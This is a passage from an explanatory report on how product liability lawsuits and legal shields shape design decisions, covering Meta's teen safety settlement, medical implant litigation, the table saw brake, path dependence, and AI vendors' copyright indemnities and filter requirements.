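Five months after the verdict, Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for everyone under 18 in the United States. The agreement settled a separate lawsuit that state attorneys general had brought in 2023 under consumer protection and children's privacy laws. A trial in that case had begun eight days earlier. Some of the terms depend on what other companies do, as The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) explains:

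| | If Meta acts alone | If its main rivals adopt similar measures |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | two hours across both apps | one hour per app |
| Default overnight block | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states over ten years | about $12.7 billion | about $5 billion more, if the larger rivals also agree to comparable payments |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, offer them a feed that is not personalised, and check ages more reliably. An independent auditor will monitor compliance. The attorney general's list does not include a ban on infinite scroll or autoplay, so teenagers can still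 scroll an endless feed, but for less time.

A federal judge signed the agreement on 26 August, giving Meta six months to finish the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The deadline is therefore about the end of February 2027.

The Los Angeles verdict probably made Meta more willing to settle, because it showed that a jury would blame a feature and that a judge would let the finding stand. A New Mexico jury's verdict the day before, which ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, probably had the same effect. Neither case required the redesign, and Meta was already moving in this direction before any jury had ruled. In September 2024, with the states' lawsuit pending, it began reminding teenagers on Instagram to leave after 60 minutes and muting their notifications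 overnight. The settlement replaced the reminder, which teenagers could ignore, with a limit they can't lift themselves.

Meta (2026) called the terms a "new industry standard" and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt them, even though this could cost it another $5 billion. It had a commercial reason to do so. It says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so it was concerned that it would lose users if it were the only one to change. The saw makers in Osorio's case, by contrast, allegedly feared that a safer design at one company would expose the others to lawsuits.

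TikTok, YouTube and Snap have mostly settled individual cases. By the end of October Meta had also settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Settling lets the companies avoid another verdict, but it delays a clear answer on which features a court would accept.

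### Did the immunity make platforms less safe?

Matthew Herrick's case against the dating app Grindr shows why critics object to Section 230. An ex-boyfriend set up false profiles in Herrick's name, and according to the lawsuit, about 1,100 men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick said that he and others had made about 100 complaints and that Grindr had no effective way to keep an abuser off the app. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Section 230 blocked his claims, including that the app's design was defective.

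In Learned Hand's terms, a better blocking tool may have cost far less than the harm it would have prevented. But Grindr did not expect to pay for that harm, so it had no legal reason to compare the two. Early dismissals also meant that plaintiffs rarely saw internal company documents, which might have shown what engineers knew. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability* argues that platforms became uniquely difficult to sue in their home country because they won broad readings of Section 230 and the First Amendment.

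The case for the immunity is strongest when the claim is about a post. EFF's *Section 230* (2025) argues that speakers should answer for their own words, and that users can speak freely only if the law protects the services that carry their speech, from email to Etsy. Without that protection, services would have the same reason to over-block as hosts that receive copyright notices, and a volunteer who runs a gardening forum would probably close it. A restaurant could get an honest review removed by sending an email, and an employer could do the same with an accurate account of harassment.

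Both sides have a good case because they are mostly talking about different decisions. A platform can't investigate each of its millions of posts, so liability for posts encourages deletion. It designs a speed filter once and can study the dangers before releasing it, much as a saw maker can test a blade guard. Liability for such a feature could make it safer without giving anyone a reason to delete what users say. Recommendation systems are harder to classify because a single formula affects how widely every post is seen. A company that feared being sued over its formula might stop recommending anything about suicide or eating disorders, including posts that help people recover.

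## How have injury lawsuits changed physical products and their supply chains?

Under product liability law, someone injured by a defective product can sue its maker, and sometimes the companies that supplied its materials. Medical devices offer unusually good evidence on how these lawsuits affect design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records applications to sell new devices, and the Patent Office records the inventions behind them, so researchers can count applications and patents before, during and after a wave of lawsuits. The economists Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School have done most of this research.

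An early study by Viscusi and Moore (1993), described in Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), found that large US companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also tended to invest more in research. This seemed to contradict business groups' long-standing argument that injury lawsuits discourage invention. But the study compared different companies over the same period, and companies in fast-changing industries may both invent more and injure more people. Later studies avoided this problem by looking at what happened when the legal risk changed.

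### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons liked its implants at first, but after several years they noticed them breaking up and patients losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, count 651 lawsuits over implants containing DuPont's polymer, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, so DuPont would have had to supply polymer for about 800 million implants to match that amount in sales.

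The law already favoured suppliers like DuPont, because a company that sells a general-purpose material is normally not liable for the finished product unless the material itself is defective. Since the 1950s DuPont had also told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they must rely on their own medical judgement. These protections helped DuPont win in court, but it still had to pay for its defence.

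DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, meaning implants left in the body for more than 30 days. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, amid lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded indemnities (contractual promises to cover their legal losses) and proof that the buyer could afford to honour them.

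Why didn't the suppliers just charge more? Galasso and Luo answer with a simple model. Let the highest price that any implant maker would pay for a unit of material be 1, and suppose the supplier sells 1 − *p* units at price *p*. Production costs nothing, but each unit brings an expected legal cost of *l*. The supplier's profit from implants is then

(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2.

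| Expected legal cost per unit | Best price | Units sold | Profit from implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1 or more | none | 0 | 0 |

As its expected legal cost rises, the supplier first raises its price and loses some customers. Once that cost reaches the most that anyone would pay, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market. It loses very little by leaving if it has other customers. The polymer industry sold about $1 of material for implants for every $20,000 it sold to other industries.

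Indemnities could not solve the problem for everyone. Vitek's bankruptcy had shown that a small company's promise might be worth little, and negotiating a separate contract with every implant maker would probably have cost more than the sales brought in. This is a consequence of the judgment-proof problem, in which a small company can't pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers then look for a larger company that can, and that company may stop dealing with small ones.

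### What the withdrawals did to new implants

To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo used software to find the patents that described implants among the 46,645 US medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They then compared technical categories consisting mostly of implant patents with other medical device categories, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers were facing lawsuits of their own, so that the results would mainly reflect the shortage of materials.

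After 1990, implant categories averaged about 0.98 patents a year each, 36% fewer than the 1.54 expected if the earlier gap between them and other devices had stayed the same. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left the market. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont. This fits the model, because suppliers still had all their other customers to invent for.

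The shortage of materials was probably the main cause of the drop in implant patents, though the study can't rule out that implant makers' own fear of being sued contributed. Foreign companies selling in the United States faced the same patients and courts but could more easily buy from suppliers abroad, and implant patents by US companies fell significantly relative to theirs. Hospital records also showed no relative drop in operations that used implants, which suggests that patients had not become afraid of them.

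Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It exempts suppliers from liability if their material is not defective and they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. Suppliers can ask a court to dismiss a case before legal costs mount up. Four to five years after the Act, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices.

The recovery in patenting is weaker evidence of liability's effect than the fall, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering stronger indemnities. Galasso and Luo call the pattern only suggestive. Patenting did not later rise above its old level, so they conclude that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

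The exemption may also have a drawback that patent counts don't measure. A supplier keeps its protection by staying out of design and testing, even if it knows something useful about how its polymer wears. The Napster ruling similarly gave programmers a reason to avoid control over their users.

It is unclear whether patients were worse off without the missing implants. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss to patients, hospitals and manufacturers at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they describe the figure as illustrative. They based it on much later data about the value of new devices and did not fully count the injuries that patients avoided. Some of the missing implants might have done serious harm, as Vitek's new and popular device did.

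### New devices wait for the lawsuits to end

DuPont could leave the implant market at almost no cost, but a company that specialises in medical devices can't give up its own products so easily. In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They looked at multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of similar lawsuits from around the country. Their data include 37 of these litigations, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies.

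The researchers compared how often a company applied to sell a new device in the same narrow product category with and without active litigation. They used other companies and categories to account for general trends. In a year without litigation, a company had about a 37% chance of filing an application in a category that was at some point the subject of lawsuits. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. It recovered around the second year after the litigation ended.

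Competitors in the same category also slowed their introduction of new devices, by about half as much. Neither the defendants nor their competitors introduced fewer devices in other categories, even closely related ones. Patenting did not slow either, so the companies seem to have kept inventing while they held back new products.

One reason to wait is that if a company releases a safer version during a lawsuit, the injured patients' lawyers may use it to argue that the old version was defective. States differ on whether a jury may hear this argument, but lawyers still advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product mid-case. The timing supports this explanation. The number of new products stayed low until the litigation ended, whether it was short or long. If engineers had only needed a few years to develop a safer device, the number should have recovered after a few years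 even in long litigations.

A device might be both dangerous enough to attract lawsuits and hard to replace, so its successor could be late even without the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo checked for this using a change in how the FDA handled reports of injuries and malfunctions. From 1999 to 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 kinds of device submit these reports in bulk, and it did not publish the 5.8 million it received this way. Only published reports made lawsuits more likely, so some companies were less likely to be sued for reasons unrelated to how often their devices failed. Comparisons based on this difference also showed that litigation reduced the number of new products.

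The Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) provided another check. It largely barred state-law claims over medical device features that the FDA had reviewed in its most demanding approval process. Lawsuits over these devices fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices. The remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with a decline in new products, possibly because they concerned manufacturing mistakes, which a company can correct without changing the design.

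These results may not apply to small companies. The sample consists of industry leaders that could afford seven years of litigation, whereas Vitek went out of business before it could bring out a safer implant. The evidence is also limited because only 28 of the sample's 2,089 product categories ever had litigation.

### Were the later devices safer?

Devices introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported problems than earlier ones, and a smaller share of the reports involved injury or death. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. If doctors used the newer devices less often, or kept them away from the sickest patients, there would have been fewer or less serious reports even if the devices were no safer.

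Patents provide some independent support. During litigation, the companies filed more patents that mentioned safety or product failures, and these made up a larger share of their research. The increase ended when the litigation did, although the resulting inventions could have kept improving products afterward.

Publicity can produce a similar change without any new legal risk. In October 2009, a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that wrong scanner settings had exposed more than 200 patients to up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents on features that control or reduce radiation with patents on other features of these machines. After the accidents became news, the safety patents more than doubled relative to the others. Some of the new features were simple warnings, while others relied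 on a long-neglected method of constructing images that was slower and less sharp but allowed much lower doses.

Hospitals carried out fewer high-radiation scans after the accidents but replaced their scanners more often. This suggests that manufacturers were responding to demand for safer machines, since the liability rules had not changed. Lawsuits also bring publicity, so some of the safety improvements in the litigation study may have come from worried customers rather than the prospect of paying damages.

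Liability can also increase demand for safety when it falls on the customer, such as a doctor who buys medical instruments. Some states cap the damages patients can win for pain and suffering, which lowers the cost of malpractice for doctors. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2018) compared states with and without caps from 1985 to 2005 and found about 14% fewer medical instrument patents where a cap applied. The effect was much larger in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry. Caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments.

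The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce their risk of being sued. In Galasso and Luo's model, doctors buy some of these devices mainly to protect themselves, with little benefit to patients.

### The table saw brake

A safer design creates a legal problem for every company that has not adopted it. In Osorio's case against Ryobi, the jury could weigh the danger of the saw against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer one. Judge Torruella held that the safer design did not have to be in use already, so Ryobi could not defend itself by arguing that its main competitors also left out the brake. The jury found Osorio 35% at fault, but this did not reduce the award because Ryobi had also broken an implied promise that the saw was fit for ordinary use.

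SawStop later sued the saw makers for conspiring to keep its brake off the market. The Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015) sets out SawStop's allegations. Several manufacturers tested the brake and got good results, and Ryobi's lawyer wanted to adopt it quickly. But at a trade association meeting in October 2001, the manufacturers allegedly agreed that either all of them would use the brake or none would, and then decided against it. If nobody sold a saw with the brake, the manufacturers could still argue in injury cases that it was not practical.

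The manufacturers also had engineering doubts, because the brake was untested in the marketplace and did nothing about kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back at the user. In 2015 the court allowed SawStop's boycott claim to continue without deciding whether it was true. SawStop lost in 2018 because it had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018), so the courts never decided whether there had been an agreement. SawStop's founder was also Osorio's main witness, so SawStop's allegations don't independently confirm Osorio's.

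A manufacturer could also have left the brake out on its own, for the same legal reason. SawStop began making its own saws with the brake in 2004, and Osorio was injured in April 2005.

The verdict did not lead most manufacturers to add a brake, partly because of patents. Bosch developed a rival system, but in January 2017 a federal trade agency barred Bosch from importing the saws because they infringed two SawStop patents. A company that adds a safety feature to avoid injury lawsuits can therefore face a patent lawsuit.

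The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tried to require the feature directly, proposing that a table saw should cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe standing in for a finger. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of at least $1.28 billion. Injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2021, although a voluntary industry standard required better blade guards throughout that time.

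The commission withdrew the proposal in September 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). The CPSC said the rule would have given the patent owner a monopoly. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, which presents the manufacturers' case, also blames patents and mentions an important one that expires in 2026. If other companies add the brake after the patents expire, that will suggest patents held them back more than a shared fear of lawsuits did.

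### Redesign, wait or withdraw

Suppose a company sells 20,000 devices a year and expects to pay $30 per device in injury claims. A safer version would cost $10 more to make but cut expected claims to $5. The company would gain $15 per device, or $300,000 a year, so it redesigns. It may gain more if buyers will pay extra for safety. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, advise managers to consider both protection against lawsuits and appeal to buyers, because features differ in how much they provide of each.

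Now suppose that 50,000 patients already have the old device and are suing, and that a redesign would help them prove the device was defective, adding $60 to the expected cost of each claim, or $3 million in total. Waiting seven years for the litigation to end would cost only $2.1 million in lost savings, so the company waits, and patients keep receiving the more dangerous version. Galasso and Luo suggest that faster litigation would bring new products back sooner. Keeping redesigns out of evidence would also help, but injured people would lose a good way to show that a safer design was feasible.

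A company that supplies five cents' worth of polymer for each device can't make the device safer by itself. Even $1 in expected legal costs per device would be 20 times its revenue from that device, so it withdraws unless the law protects it or a customer can credibly promise to pay its losses.

Galasso and Luo suggest that large suppliers to AI and robotics companies might also abandon risky customers, many of which are start-ups that could go bankrupt. This is conjecture, because their data come from medical devices and the materials used in them. It is most plausible for a supplier that earns little from the risky customers, as DuPont did. A supplier that earned most of its revenue from such customers would have much more reason to stay and make its product safer.

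## What makes a design outlast the lawsuit that prompted it?

Medical device companies went back to launching new products about two years after their lawsuits ended. YouTube kept expanding Content ID even after a judge had twice ruled in its favour. Legal risk prompted both the pause in launches and Content ID, so something else must explain why only Content ID lasted. Economists have studied a similar puzzle in technology, where a design can long outlast the problem it solved.

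### The keyboard that stayed

The best-known example of a design outlasting its original purpose is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so he spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. Mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. By the 1890s, other typewriter mechanisms had largely removed the jamming problem, and a rival layout called the Ideal had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines with these other mechanisms began offering QWERTY as well.

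David calls a sequence like this path-dependent, meaning that events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome. He gives three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. First, a typist's skill was useful only on a matching keyboard. Second, offices that bought QWERTY machines gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. Third, typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

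Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put the argument into a model. Suppose companies choose one after another between designs A and B, and each design becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Some companies naturally prefer A. They get a value of *a* from A and a smaller value, *b*, from B, plus *r* for every earlier adopter of the design they choose. They will pick B despite their preference if

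*r*(*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>) > *a* − *b*

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters. If *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *r* is 0.1, B needs a lead of more than 40 companies. After that, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, every newcomer chooses the same design whatever it would naturally prefer.

In Arthur's model the early lead comes from chance, but a lawsuit could also produce one. If fear of a ruling pushes the first 41 companies to B, the next company will choose B even if a higher court has since reversed the ruling. Arthur also found that such a lead is hard to undo with ordinary taxes or subsidies, which suggests that a modest change in liability might not undo it either.

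The model fits some designs prompted by liability better than others. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. A shared database of song fingerprints also gains value, to some extent, as more companies use it. A filter that one company runs on its own servers gains much less from wider adoption, because it works equally well whether or not a competitor has one.

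### The case against lock-in

Critics doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad design. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people often conflate. An early choice may have lasting effects and still be the best one. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or people may keep a worse design even though they know of a better one and could feasibly switch. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but think the third is rare, because whoever would gain from a switch has a reason to pay for it.

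Their main example is Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so RCA could offer four hours of recording when Betamax offered two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax, and by mid-1979 the ratio was more than two to one. Buyers therefore abandoned the early leader quickly when a rival offered something they wanted.

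Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the keyboard story. David had repeated a claim, based on US Navy experiments, that an employer could recover within ten days the cost of retraining typists on a more efficient layout. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why so few employers retrained their typists. Hossain and Morgan later looked for lasting lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

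This criticism is persuasive about ordinary products, but designs adopted for legal reasons could still persist. A company may rationally keep a filter because removing it would cost more than it would save. The people the filter harms may also be unable to pay for a change. A buyer who wanted longer recordings could choose VHS, but thousands of bloggers who each lose one lawful post can't easily pool their money to buy a better takedown system. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their conclusion to private markets and acknowledge that less is known outside them.

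### Money already spent

Sunk costs are the simplest reason for a design to last. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a company will keep using old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running something better. The same reasoning applies to precautions taken for legal reasons.

Suppose a filter costs $2 million to build and $100,000 a year to run, and saves $1 million a year in expected legal losses. It pays for itself in a little over two years. A court then narrows the liability, and the saving falls to $150,000 a year. A company without a filter would no longer build one, because it would take 40 years to recover the cost. But a company that already has one would keep it, because the $2 million is already spent and the filter still saves $50,000 a year more than it costs to run.

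Sunk costs protect the filter only until it needs replacing. If a new kind of model requires a new filter, the company has to decide again whether to spend $2 million, so sunk costs protect a design for less time in a fast-changing industry.

Competition can prolong a response that would otherwise lapse. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers of its Copilot assistants from copyright claims over the assistants' output. IBM made a similar promise for its AI platform three weeks later, and Google followed in October, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*. A vendor that withdrew its promise now while its rivals kept theirs would give cautious business customers a reason to leave.

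### Filters as a condition of legal protection

Those promises are indemnities, and the main vendors make them conditional. If a publisher sues a bank over a passage that an AI model wrote for the bank, the vendor takes over the defence only if the bank has kept to the terms. Under Microsoft's terms, the customer "must not have disabled, evaded, disrupted, or interfered with the content filters" or other safety systems. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, withdraw the protection if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features".

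Anthropic's wording is more general. The clause in Law Insider's *Claims Against Customer Sample Clauses* covers the model's outputs and its training data, provided the customer follows the company's terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to follow its usage policy. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes exclusions Anthropic set when it introduced the indemnity.

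| Vendor | Condition about filters | Examples of what the indemnity leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Customer must leave filters and other safety systems in place | Trademark claims; output the customer should know is likely to infringe |
| OpenAI | Customer and its users must use the relevant filters and safety features | Output that someone has modified; beta services; synthetic voices made from text prompts |
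| Anthropic | No filter named in the clause; use must follow the terms | Modified output; output combined with other companies' technology |

Microsoft sets out the most detailed requirements for customers who can configure a product themselves. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* covers companies that build applications on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. These companies must give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright, test the application for reproduced material, deal with any significant copying they find, and keep the test report in case of a claim. An application that writes open-ended text must block passages that match protected material and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. One that writes code may label a match instead of blocking it, but the customer must then comply with the licence for the matched code.

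These conditions turn one company's precaution into a requirement for thousands of others. Suppose a customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of facing a $5 million claim. The customer would lose protection worth $5,000 a year by switching off the filter, so it has a financial reason to keep the filter on even if the filter has never stopped an infringing sentence.

Microsoft can also tighten the conditions without renegotiating each contract. It lists the safeguards on a separate page, and existing customers generally have six months to adopt any new safeguard. Since August 2026, a single clause has applied the list to every covered product with configurable safety systems. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) warns that customers can lose protection under this clause even if they never change the default settings.

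The conditions' effect on customers' behaviour depends on whether customers think they can meet them. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, expected few customers to do so. A customer that has already failed one condition loses nothing more by switching off the filter.

The contracts also depend partly on the law. Microsoft and OpenAI want customers to keep filters on because the companies have agreed to pay for infringements that the filters might prevent. If courts made infringement claims hopeless, the vendors could drop the requirement to keep filters on in their next update, and customers would have little reason to object. Such a contract can spread a filter's use and delay its removal, but it probably can't keep the filter in place for decades by itself.

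### Insurance against AI claims

Insurers could also require safer designs, but many have begun by refusing to cover AI risks. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion of AI-related claims for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional clauses that let them leave generative AI out of general liability cover from January 2026.

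An insurance exclusion leaves a company to pay for its own losses without specifying what it should build. This strengthens the company's incentive to prevent those losses if it has enough money to pay for them. But a start-up with few assets may go uninsured, which brings back the judgment-proof problem.

Insurance tied to a technical standard would affect design more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. If large customers required such insurance, a developer that removed an audited safeguard could lose its coverage and then sales. One company's product is not enough to show that this is happening across the industry.

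### Designs that earn money

A company is much less likely to remove a precaution that brings in revenue, as Content ID does for YouTube. Sample licences likewise pay the owners of old recordings, who will defend the licensing system however the case law changes.

That revenue still depends on copyright, because song owners could not collect from other people's videos if they had no right to object to them. But it doesn't depend on YouTube's risk of being sued, so a ruling that protected platforms completely would leave most of the business intact.

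### When a precaution becomes the standard

Courts can also make a voluntary precaution hard to give up. Judge Learned Hand decided another barge case fifteen years before the one in which he set out his formula. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of their barges off New Jersey. The government weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had already taken shelter. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the warning because their private radio sets were not working.

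In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable because their owner had not supplied radios, even though only one towing line did so. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful to a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges. Since some owners had thought radios necessary, the court could at least say that those owners were right.

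Hand's reasoning makes a precaution hard to drop. Once a few companies show that it is affordable and works, an injured person can cite them against everyone else. A company that removes the precaution is in a worse position, because its own past use shows that it could have kept the precaution. The same reasoning might make companies reluctant to go first, which is what SawStop alleged about the other saw makers.

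The ruling has limits that matter for software. It concerns negligence, but a direct copyright infringer can be liable however careful it was. The ruling also relied on radios being cheap and dependable, and a company could reasonably argue that a filter that blocks a lot of lawful text is very different.

A statute or regulation can set the standard more explicitly, as Europe's copyright directive nearly does for upload filters, but it protects a design only while it remains valid. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule for a "broadcast flag", a signal that would let broadcasters restrict the redistribution of digital television. The commission then considered thirteen technologies for complying with the rule. In May 2005 a federal appeals court held that the commission had no authority to impose it.

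Once a court or statute requires a precaution, the original lawsuit may stop mattering because a new legal duty has replaced it. This persistence differs from QWERTY's because the company would still face a penalty for changing the design.

### Products that can be redesigned after sale

Hand could judge a tug by the equipment it carried when it left port, but software makers can often change their products after people have started using them. Picker (2005), in *Rewinding Sony*, argued that this should change what the law expects. Unlike Sony with the Betamax, a company whose product connects to the internet can see how people use it and send out a new version.

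Picker objected that the Sony rule gave companies no reason to make even cheap improvements. A product might have $10 million worth of lawful uses and $100 worth of infringing uses that a $5 change would eliminate. The change is worth making, but the product is legal without it, so the company has no legal reason to spend the $5.

He proposed two rules. A company that kept control of its product would still get the Sony ruling's protection, but would have a continuing duty to reduce infringement as it learned how people used the product. A company that gave up control would face a tougher test, perhaps whether infringement was the product's main use. The Napster ruling gave companies an incentive to give up control, and these rules would reverse it.

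Picker wanted to limit the duty. The trial judge in the Napster case had ordered the company to block every song it had been told about, but Picker noted the rule of thumb that the last 10% of a problem takes 90% of the effort. He suggested that after a few rounds of improvement, the law might make someone else bear the cost of further changes.

US copyright law has not adopted this proposal, and neither the Grokster nor the Cox ruling imposed such a duty. Picker's distinction is still useful for predicting how designs change. Snap could remove its speed filter from an app people already had, but Ryobi could not add a brake to a saw it had already sold. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers is in Snap's position. A developer that releases open weights, meaning the model's numerical parameters are available for anyone to download, is closer to Ryobi's.

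Remote updating makes a continuing duty practical, so courts or regulators may expect the developer to keep improving a safeguard. Without such a duty, the developer can also easily switch the safeguard off remotely. Under a duty like Picker's, the practice of having a filter lasts, though the filter itself may change every few months.

### Four tests of persistence

The economics and the legal cases suggest that a design that began as a response to liability is more likely to last if the company has sunk a lot of money into it, if contracts or insurers require it, if it earns money of its own, or if courts or statutes treat it as the expected standard. These four tests are a new synthesis, not an established method, and neither David nor Hand proposed them.

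The tests probably don't deserve equal weight. Revenue and legal standards can keep a design alive after the original threat has disappeared. Sunk costs matter less at each replacement, and a contract may change as soon as the vendor's own risk does. Applied to the earlier cases, the tests give these results:

| Response to liability | Large sunk costs | Required by contracts or insurers | Earns its own money | Expected standard | What happened later |
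|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's Content ID | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Nearly, in Europe | YouTube expanded it after winning in court |
| Clearing samples | No | Probably, by record labels | Yes, for owners | Yes, in part of the US | Continued after the 2016 ruling |
| File sharing without a central index | No | No | No | No | Licensed services returned to central servers |
| Refusing to supply implant makers | No | No | No | No | Implant patents recovered four to five years after Congress protected suppliers |
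| Delaying new medical devices | No | No | No | No | Launches recovered about two years after litigation |
| Closing Craigslist's personals | No | No | No | No | Still closed after a court read the law narrowly |
| Internet providers closing accounts | No | No | No, it loses customers | Less so since the Cox ruling | Too early to tell |

Aereo's antennas are not in the table because the tests concern what happens when liability eases, and Aereo's liability increased when the Supreme Court ruled against the design.

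Craigslist's decision to close its personals section passes none of the tests, yet the section never came back. The tests don't account for cases where a company withdraws a product and its users go elsewhere. They are better suited to features that a company has to keep running.

The rest of the table fits the tests well, as expected, since these cases helped suggest them. The table also has more evidence about designs fading than about designs lasting. Only Content ID both clearly passes more than one test and has continued for years after its owner won the main lawsuit it faced. Clearance's survival is weaker evidence because it still has a legal basis in the Sixth Circuit.

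A better way to check the four tests is to make predictions before the outcome is known and set a deadline. Implant patents took four to five years to recover, so five years seems fair. The tests predict that internet providers will close far fewer accounts per thousand infringement notices by March 2031, five years after the Cox ruling. If providers still close accounts at about the old rate, with no new law or contract requiring it, the tests leave out something important, perhaps habit. The tests would also be wrong if companies quickly dropped designs that earned money and had become a legal standard. If designs that were cheap to run generally lasted and expensive ones disappeared, whatever their scores, running costs alone would predict persistence better than all four tests.

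## Do the old legal shields cover AI, and can developers design their way under them?

Liability can keep an AI safeguard in place only if developers can be held liable. Section 230, the copyright safe harbour and the limits on secondary liability all protect companies from liability for what other people do. These protections fit AI developers poorly, because a model writes text that nobody else has written. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks such as shopping or coding, also takes actions that nobody chose individually. Courts have begun to decide which protections still apply, mostly in early rulings that higher courts could reverse.

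### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided. A company counts as a provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. An AI company may therefore also count as a provider of its model's answer, even though a user typed the prompt.

Few of the rulings so far concern chatbots. Trial judges in California have mostly considered AI and automated tools on social media:

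| Case | What the software did | Did Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Moderated users' posts | Yes |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (2026) | Spread scammers' advertisements | Yes |
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Allegedly optimised the look of scam advertisements | Not at an early stage |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Allegedly wrote part of the scam advertisements | Not at an early stage |

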